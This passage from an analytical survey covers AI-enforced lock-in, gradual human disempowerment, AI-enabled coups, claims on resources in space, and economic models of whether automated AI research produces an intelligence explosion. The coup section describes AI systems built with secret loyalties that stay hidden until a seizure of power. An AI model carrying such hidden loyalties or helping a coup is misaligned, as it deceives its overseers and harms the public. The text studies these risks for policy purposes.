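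Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later provided one in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) They say that a feature of society is locked in once people can be much surer than before how it will turn out in the long run. MacAskill summarises their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It has four parts:

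1. The people in power write down what they want to preserve, such as a constitution, and train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it.
2. They store copies of this AI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy or alter it.
3. They put it in charge of the police and army, which consist of machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
4. No outside power is strong enough to overthrow them.

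Copying an AI's values protects them from gradual corruption. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and the AI's caretakers restore damaged copies every year to match the majority. A single copy would probably not survive a century intact. With nine copies, at least five would have to fail in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 80 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a computer virus could damage all nine at once. Copying would also reproduce any misunderstanding of the constitution in the original.

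An AI that governs for centuries would also have to learn, and learning might change its aims. The remedy is to reload the original AI periodically and have it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. But Madison's ghost would be little help with a case about the rights of digital minds, because even perfectly preserved values can leave it unclear what to do in a situation nobody foresaw.

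The mechanism needs no feedback loop and could take decades to set up, but it does need reliable alignment, which developers do not yet have. Reliable alignment would therefore reduce one danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe while making it easier for human rulers to entrench themselves.

### Choices that last without a lock

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas a ruler might be able to change a society but never want to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilisation's existence, and predictably make the future better or worse. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter thousands of years later.

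Besides AI enforcement, he thinks technology could preserve values by preventing the turnover of people. If Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him closely, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have grown old. Governments might also design the minds of later generations, most of whom could be AI systems. A dictator would then not need to spy on citizens, because they would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, parents and developers might pass on the moral views of their time so faithfully that nobody would be left to question them.

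Rulers would not need all these tools from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that makes itself secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the regime becomes safer with each period. If the regime had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, or about 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If that chance halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

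MacAskill suggests that the process may already have begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for more than two centuries. If the country led the world in AI and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders would have shaped the very long-run future much as they wished. His personal estimate is that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

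### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, which gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

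For more than a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI could do the work more cheaply, a firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, and what people wanted would have less effect on what firms produced.

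AI could also make governments less dependent on their people. Governments now need people to pay taxes, work as officials and obey orders as soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat the population. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. But even oil states have needed workers, and oilfield strikes in 1978 helped bring down the shah of Iran. A government that ran its oilfields with AI systems and robots would not be vulnerable to such strikes.

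Using one institution to fix a problem in another may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed after losing their jobs. But they would then rely for money on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to make further automation more popular.

This kind of loss could be irreversible because strikes, boycotts and mutinies work by withholding something that others need. Once nobody needs human labour, people have nothing to withhold. They might still be rich and hold elections, but be unable to change anything important. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to get food and shelter in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent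 this. They recommend at least measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and of major business decisions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. Jedlička argues that accounts of disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it. They show a society sliding into catastrophe with almost no opposition, although earlier technologies provoked conflict and sometimes changed course because of it. People also respond to what they expect, so a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to. Fear of AI could cause an upheaval in the same way, before AI was capable of replacing anyone. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

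Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Opposition is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people, but the harm is hardest to see then. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but people could still lose the conflict. He lists lock-in among the social processes that could shape the outcome.

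### Seizing power with AI

A small group might try to take power. Even a dictator needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse an order or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove that check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone who helped build those systems could give them a loyalty that stayed secret until the coup. Or a few people at an AI company could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and design weapons better than anyone else.

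Keeping the best models to oneself would be far more dangerous during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage. The other methods could work even if AI progressed at an ordinary pace. An army might replace its soldiers with machines over 20 years, one unit at a time, each time to save money or lives, and no one might notice until the end that nobody was left to refuse an illegal order. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a coup possible even if none of the people who bought the machines intended one.

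MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human seizure of power may be possible earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because it is easier for AI to overthrow a government with the help of people who already have some power. They want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do in cases such as the president giving an order that may violate the constitution. An AI that refused too readily would be overruling an elected government on its own judgement, but one that never refused would be ideal for a coup. Developers and legislators can still debate in public when an AI should refuse, but after a successful coup the new rulers would decide that themselves.

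### The first claims on resources in space

Rules for claiming resources in space show how an obscure decision could last. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but does not clearly settle who owns the material a company mines from an asteroid. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the treaty, the last significant international agreement on space, has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In 2025 they expected major new agreements by around 2027.

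Suppose that asteroid material belongs to whoever claims it first, and that two countries send out robots that mine asteroids and build more robots. Each country's industry in space doubles every year, but one country starts three years before the other, so its industry is always eight times as large. If both claim material in proportion to their industry, the leader will own eight-ninths of it when the unclaimed material runs out. The growth rate is constant, so this outcome does not require an accelerating feedback loop, but it does require fast growth. At 3 per cent a year, the same head start would give the leader only about 52 per cent.

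Other countries could challenge the rule in the early years, while the leader's machines still needed parts and launches from Earth. Later, those countries might be unable to. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the Sun gives out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of the Sun's output could outgrow and dominate its rivals without attacking them.

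The first allocation of star systems beyond our own might be permanent. MacAskill thinks a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. An auction would not avoid the problem, because it would favour whoever was richest at the time. He concedes that this sounds like science fiction. The claim about defence also involves weapons and distances that nobody has experience with.

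A temporary rule would be easier to correct than a permanent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, and a requirement for broad international agreement before any mission leaves the solar system. Later governments could lift these rules if they proved to be a mistake, but could not recall a probe already travelling at close to the speed of light. However, countries would have to adopt the rules before any one country was strong enough to ignore them.

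### What brought down earlier regimes

Many rulers have claimed that their regimes would last for ever, or nearly so, and all have been wrong. The Nazis promised a thousand-year empire that survived for 12 years. MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux but does not think this shows that the flux will continue. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. His argument depends on whether AI would remove what has kept societies changing.

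AI could allow a regime to outlast its ruler. Francisco Franco governed Spain for 36 years, and the country held free elections less than two years after he died. An AI built to enforce his laws would have kept running after his death. AI could also replace subordinates who might refuse orders. The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, whereas machines built to follow orders would have stormed it. However, until robots can do nearly all physical work, even a regime with an automated army will need people to run its power stations and chip factories, and those people could still refuse to work.

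AI would be less effective at preventing rulers from changing their minds. Faithful copies can keep a constitution the same, but rulers who have kept the power to rewrite it may do so, and a ruling group can split over what it wants to preserve. MacAskill allows that a dictator might reconsider or give up power, but he considers this unlikely because dictators do not have to listen to people who disagree with them.

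New inventions have also upset many regimes. MacAskill expects this to stop at technological maturity, when almost nothing important is left to invent. Until then, AI would make the disruption worse. If a century of inventions arrived in a decade, a government would face about ten times as many surprises each year, and better forecasting might not be enough to keep up.

AI does less to remove foreign rivals than any other cause of change. Allied armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and loyal machines would have saved it only if they had been stronger than those armies. MacAskill describes two ways this pressure could end. One country or alliance could become far stronger than the rest, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last. He expects one power to pull ahead mainly because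 an intelligence explosion would magnify a small lead, so this part of his case does depend on an explosion.

If AI improved more slowly, several powers would probably keep competing, which would make it harder for any one of them to impose its values on the world. But competition would not protect people from gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to be one of its main causes, because each government would fear falling behind if it kept people in jobs that AI could do better.

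## Whether AI research gains outrun diminishing returns

Thorstad and Bostrom disagreed about whether AI would get better at research faster than new ideas got harder to find. A standard economic model reduces this question to one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Most central estimates are somewhat above 1, but they rest on poor data.

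### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain technological progress across a whole economy. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more research labour. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

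growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

If the number of researchers never changed, this rate would fall as software improved. With β at 1, it would halve every time quality doubled. For the rate to stay constant, *E*^λ has to rise exactly as fast as *A*^β, which means quality doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, and this ratio is *r*. One way to estimate *r* from history is to divide the number of doublings of software quality over some period by the number of doublings of research effort.

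Suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises as software improves whenever λ is greater than β. With *r* at 1.4, doubling the research effort makes software about 2.6 times as efficient, which is more than enough to double the effort again. With *r* at 0.8, it makes software only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

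(Readers who turn to Ord should know that he uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His *r* passes 1 at the same point as the ratio λ/β, but the two numbers generally differ.)

The step from *A* to *E* is exact only when better software makes AI cheaper to run. Developers can also use better software to train a more capable system, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers such a system would be worth. Chan and colleagues assume the number rises in proportion to *A*, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord says this kind of model really describes an explosion of labour. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

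### Estimates from papers and payrolls

The estimates that most later work relies on come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers to stand for research effort, and earlier estimates of how quickly software had improved to stand for results. They did this for three fields:

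| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central values are above 1, but two of the intervals include values well below it. Even these intervals may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They also had to choose a prior for the likely values of *r*, and chose one under which exponential growth was the typical outcome.

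Ho and Whitfill tried a second method with data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Over the same period, the efficiency of language model software in general grew about threefold a year. If staff are the only input, *r* is about 1.3. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, because it accounts for about that share of research spending, which lowers *r* to about 0.96. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether compute counts as research effort.

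Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had asked the same question in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 report for Forethought. They compared how quickly software had improved in several areas with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4. That range is taken from Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The comparison also includes an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found an *r* of 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

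The chess result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the field with the best measurements has a central estimate below 1. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, so researchers can follow their progress year by year, and Ho and Whitfill consider these data much better than anything available for language models. But chess programmers were improving one narrow kind of program, and people who build language models may have many more directions to try.

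### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central values were right. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Software improvements currently halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues took this as the first doubling of *A*. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long:

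4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 + … months.

Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Like Yudkowsky's series of shrinking research rounds, this series has a finite sum of 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, at which point the model reaches a singularity. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it is ten times its starting value with 1.9 months to go and a hundred times with about six days to go. Chan and colleagues do not believe this final acceleration would happen. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and hardware can only run so fast. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, so the equations might fail well before the seventeenth month.

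A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and made one another more productive. In theoretical work, λ is usually at most 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and say they cannot reliably estimate λ and β separately from the data, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

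If λ falls to 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, β must fall to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 23 months. If duplication were bad enough to reduce λ to 0.5, that tenfold speed-up would take 44 months. The table compares these cases with one in which *r* is below 1. In every case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Progress ten times as fast | Singularity |
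|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.39 | 1.00 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 91% | 44 months | 49 months |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 115% | never | never |

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. For a legislature, the difference between 17 and 44 months could matter as much as the difference between an *r* of 1.1 and 0.9.

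In the last row, nine doublings take 75 months, compared with about 40 at a steady pace, and by the end software is improving less than a third as fast as at the start. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation would probably raise that pace immediately, which weakens the sceptical reading that the feedback loop is dying out. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens the company can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses for a day's research work. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low figure is far above the few thousand researchers at a leading company today.

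Suppose this enormous workforce made research only ten times as fast at first. With *r* at 0.8, the nine doublings would then take seven and a half months instead of 75 months. Even though progress would slow throughout, those months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace. With *r* below 1, the burst would fade by itself, which would give institutions a chance to catch up afterwards if nothing irreversible had happened by then.

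These figures also cover only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress would make overall AI progress only about five times as fast as it is now.

### Why the estimates could be wrong in either direction

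The main reason to think that the estimates of *r* are too high is that AI companies were rapidly buying more compute while their software improved, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from research. Some better methods are valuable only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶.

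Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. Changes whose value grows with the size of the training run accounted for a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, most of the apparent gain from research came from running a few good ideas on bigger computers, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without bigger computers. The finding is uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

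The estimates could also be too low. Most measure only pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training that produced reasoning models. They also tend to assume that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of about ten times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Growing tenfold takes about 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold, so if research effort grew no faster than previously thought, this correction alone would roughly double *r*.

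Errors in counting researchers have a less predictable effect. Language model researchers use ideas from computer vision, and AI companies use ideas from universities, so a count that covers one field or one company misses some of the work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding academics would raise *r*, because the number of academics has probably grown more slowly than the number of company staff. But most academic papers have nothing to do with language models, so including them all would distort the count in another way.

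The Epoch AI article concludes that an explosion is possible but less likely than its author thought before examining the evidence, mainly because of the role of compute. It gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would make software 100,000 times as efficient within a year. That is nearly 17 doublings in twelve months, faster than any row of the table above. Someone can therefore doubt that an explosion is likely and still give a fairly high probability to an extreme one.

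### More AI researchers, or better ones

The standard model treats a large number of weak researchers as a perfect substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In October 2026 Tadepalli published a model that divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

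To sustain an explosion, AI must both become more efficient and learn new tasks. If it became more efficient but never learned the remaining tasks, the people doing those tasks would limit progress. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same computers over more work. The number of AI researchers would then stay fixed while ideas got harder to find, so progress would eventually slow. Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of *r* and shows that an explosion requires both to be above 1. The share of work left to people must shrink fast enough, but it need not reach zero.

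AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to outrun diminishing returns.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. With METR's 96 timed tasks as a guide to how much work consists of long tasks and how much of short ones, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. This gives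 an *r* of 3.45 for capability, well above 1.

This second figure depends on the large assumption that the hardest parts of research, such as choosing which problem to work on, resemble longer programming tasks. METR chose its tasks partly because people could time them and check the results, so the tasks may not represent this kind of work. If AI improved rapidly at long tasks but not at the hardest parts of research, capability could be the real obstacle.

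Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from the range that published evidence supports:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the first row as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion. The ranges reflect disagreements in the literature, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the biggest obstacles. People also do some of the work at every stage of the model, so it can't show what would happen if AI did all of it. An AI with better research judgement than any person would count in the model only as a more efficient AI.

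Whether an explosion occurs in the model depends much more on the rate of efficiency progress than on the other five inputs. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

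Published estimates of this rate differ enormously. One, based on the falling price of running openly available models, implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year, which would put *r* for efficiency at about 1.4. Another counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that do not depend on larger training runs, and gives about 9 per cent a year and an *r* of about 0.1. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from pooling these with two other estimates, so it is close to 1 because it is a compromise between estimates that range from a strong loop to an almost absent one.

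Tadepalli argues that if efficiency is the weaker condition, governments could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency alone, however capable AI became. At the central estimate, they would need to reduce its returns by only about 6 per cent, but at the top of the 95 per cent interval, where *r* for efficiency is 2.5, they would need to reduce them by 60 per cent. A government would have to know which estimate was closer to the truth before setting the limit. The limit would also restrict the progress that makes AI cheaper for everyone else.

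### What would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments. They suggest giving AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to find out how many useful innovations they produce with less compute. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data.

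An experiment could estimate *r* directly by holding compute fixed and varying the research labour. A company could give several matched groups of AI agents the same computers and starting model, but let some groups do ten times as much work as others. It would then measure how much each group reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The difference between the groups that did more work and those that did less would give an estimate of λ. Repeating this for several rounds, with each group starting from its own improved software, would show how quickly gains became harder to find, which would give an estimate of β.

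Such an experiment would avoid the worst problem with the historical data, which is that compute and research effort grew together. But a convincing test of methods for the largest models would need about as much compute as training one, so only a few companies could run it. As a cheaper first step, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

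*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that experiments in the next year or two probably cannot settle the matter. Today's AI probably cannot do every part of AI research, so any group of agents working alone will eventually run out of problems it can solve. Its returns will then fall, even if a slightly better AI could have kept making progress. A low estimate of *r* from today's agents would therefore be only weak evidence against a later explosion. A high estimate would be much more informative, because the agents would have achieved it despite their limitations.

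Waiting for visible acceleration would be a poor substitute for these measurements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold much like *r* = 1 and shows that a system can cross it long before anyone notices. The same is true in the growth model. If *r* were 1.02 and β were 1, ten doublings would take three and a half years, and progress would then be only about 15 per cent faster than at the start. Fast progress does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining either, since a company can also speed up research by spending more money. And the loop may stop sustaining itself later, because *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches whatever limits exist.

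Burtsev also shows why measurements from a single company could mislead. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 as much at that company and 0.4 as much at its rival, which copies the idea. An auditor who examined either company alone would conclude that its self-improvement was fading, because 0.7 is less than 1. But across both companies, each improvement leads to further improvements worth 1.1 times as much, so progress accelerates at both.

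## Whether compute and training time limit the acceleration

The standard model predicts that progress will accelerate when *r* is above 1, but it assumes that AI researchers have everything they need, including computers for experiments, data to train on, and time for training runs to finish. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if many good ideas were left to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shortage of computers could keep progress from accelerating. In its model, progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement speeds up research by 0.3 per cent directly, because new methods build on old ones, and by another 0.8 per cent because the AI doing the research is more capable. The total is 1.1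 per cent, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of computers halved the second effect, the total would be 0.7 per cent and progress would slow.

They estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For that, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the actual increase has been around 9 per cent per point. This is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it has been rising.

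### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. Suppose AI supplied a million extra researchers while the stock of compute stayed the same. They might design their experiments carefully enough to learn far more from each one, or they might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. Let *K* be the compute available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour. If the two have equal weight,

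research effort = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and *K* stays fixed. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort about 30-fold, and a million times as much raises it about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour almost doubles research effort, but no amount of labour can fully double it. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

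Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much AI companies increased their compute per employee in response. A large increase suggests that compute and researchers can replace each other. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when salaries doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. On this evidence, a shortage of compute would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

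But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the training runs they are trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

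The results are opposite because compute got cheaper relative to researchers, but the largest training runs grew so fast that experiments at that scale got more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was and the largest run becomes 100 times as big, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before.

Whitfill and Wu checked both estimates in several ways:

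| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even the optimistic version does not always show that labour can replace compute.

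The pessimistic estimate has a worse problem because companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

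Whether a given *r* produces an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves about a third for labour, so *r* would have to be above about 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves.

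Better software does not automatically remove the compute limit, because it reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for the full training run it is meant to imitate by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict the results of a full training run from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions to remove the limit.

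Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed on whether small training runs can predict what will work in large ones. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small runs, and more research might improve their methods. But small runs can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the run. A company could settle much of the question by checking its records to see how often its small experiments correctly predicted what would work in its largest models.

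### What happens when data run short

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can also write demonstrations for a model to learn from, but they may have little to teach a model that is already better than they are.

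Developers get round a lack of good data with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts. The method also suits AI research, because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether it works better. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a lack of good data to hold AI back, and others who argue that most progress in algorithms lets developers get more out of the data they already have.

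Data may therefore have more effect on which abilities grow quickly than on whether any do. Ord points out that training data contain little of what people know but can't put into words, so even a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and note that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. This would be only partly reassuring, because some of the dangers of an explosion might arrive well before the benefits. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into another computer has worked, for example, but not whether a new drug cures people.

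### Tasks left to people, and help from hardware

In Thorstad's example, automating nine-tenths of a job made the whole job only ten times as fast. The limit is higher if researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Tadepalli derives a general formula. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and there is no limit on how much of it companies can run, research capacity can be at most

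1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could manage alone. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and is below 1. If tasks can't replace one another at all, automating 90 per cent of them raises capacity at most tenfold, and automating 99 per cent raises it at most a hundredfold. With σ at 0.5, the limits are 100 and 10,000. At any given moment the remaining human work sets a ceiling, but the ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over more of that work.

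The argument so far has assumed a fixed stock of hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and models several fields of research that help one another. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. More advanced technology also raises economic output, which pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be.

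A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which AI did all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent this, provided that AI learned to do them fast enough. It is unclear whether AI would, because Chan and colleagues observe that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

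Forethought's earlier analysis, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, not measurements. If they are about right, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest and the easiest for governments to monitor, because chip factories are hard to hide. The software loop, which could outpace a government within months, is the least likely to sustain acceleration, but its chance is still about even.

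### Work that has to be done in sequence

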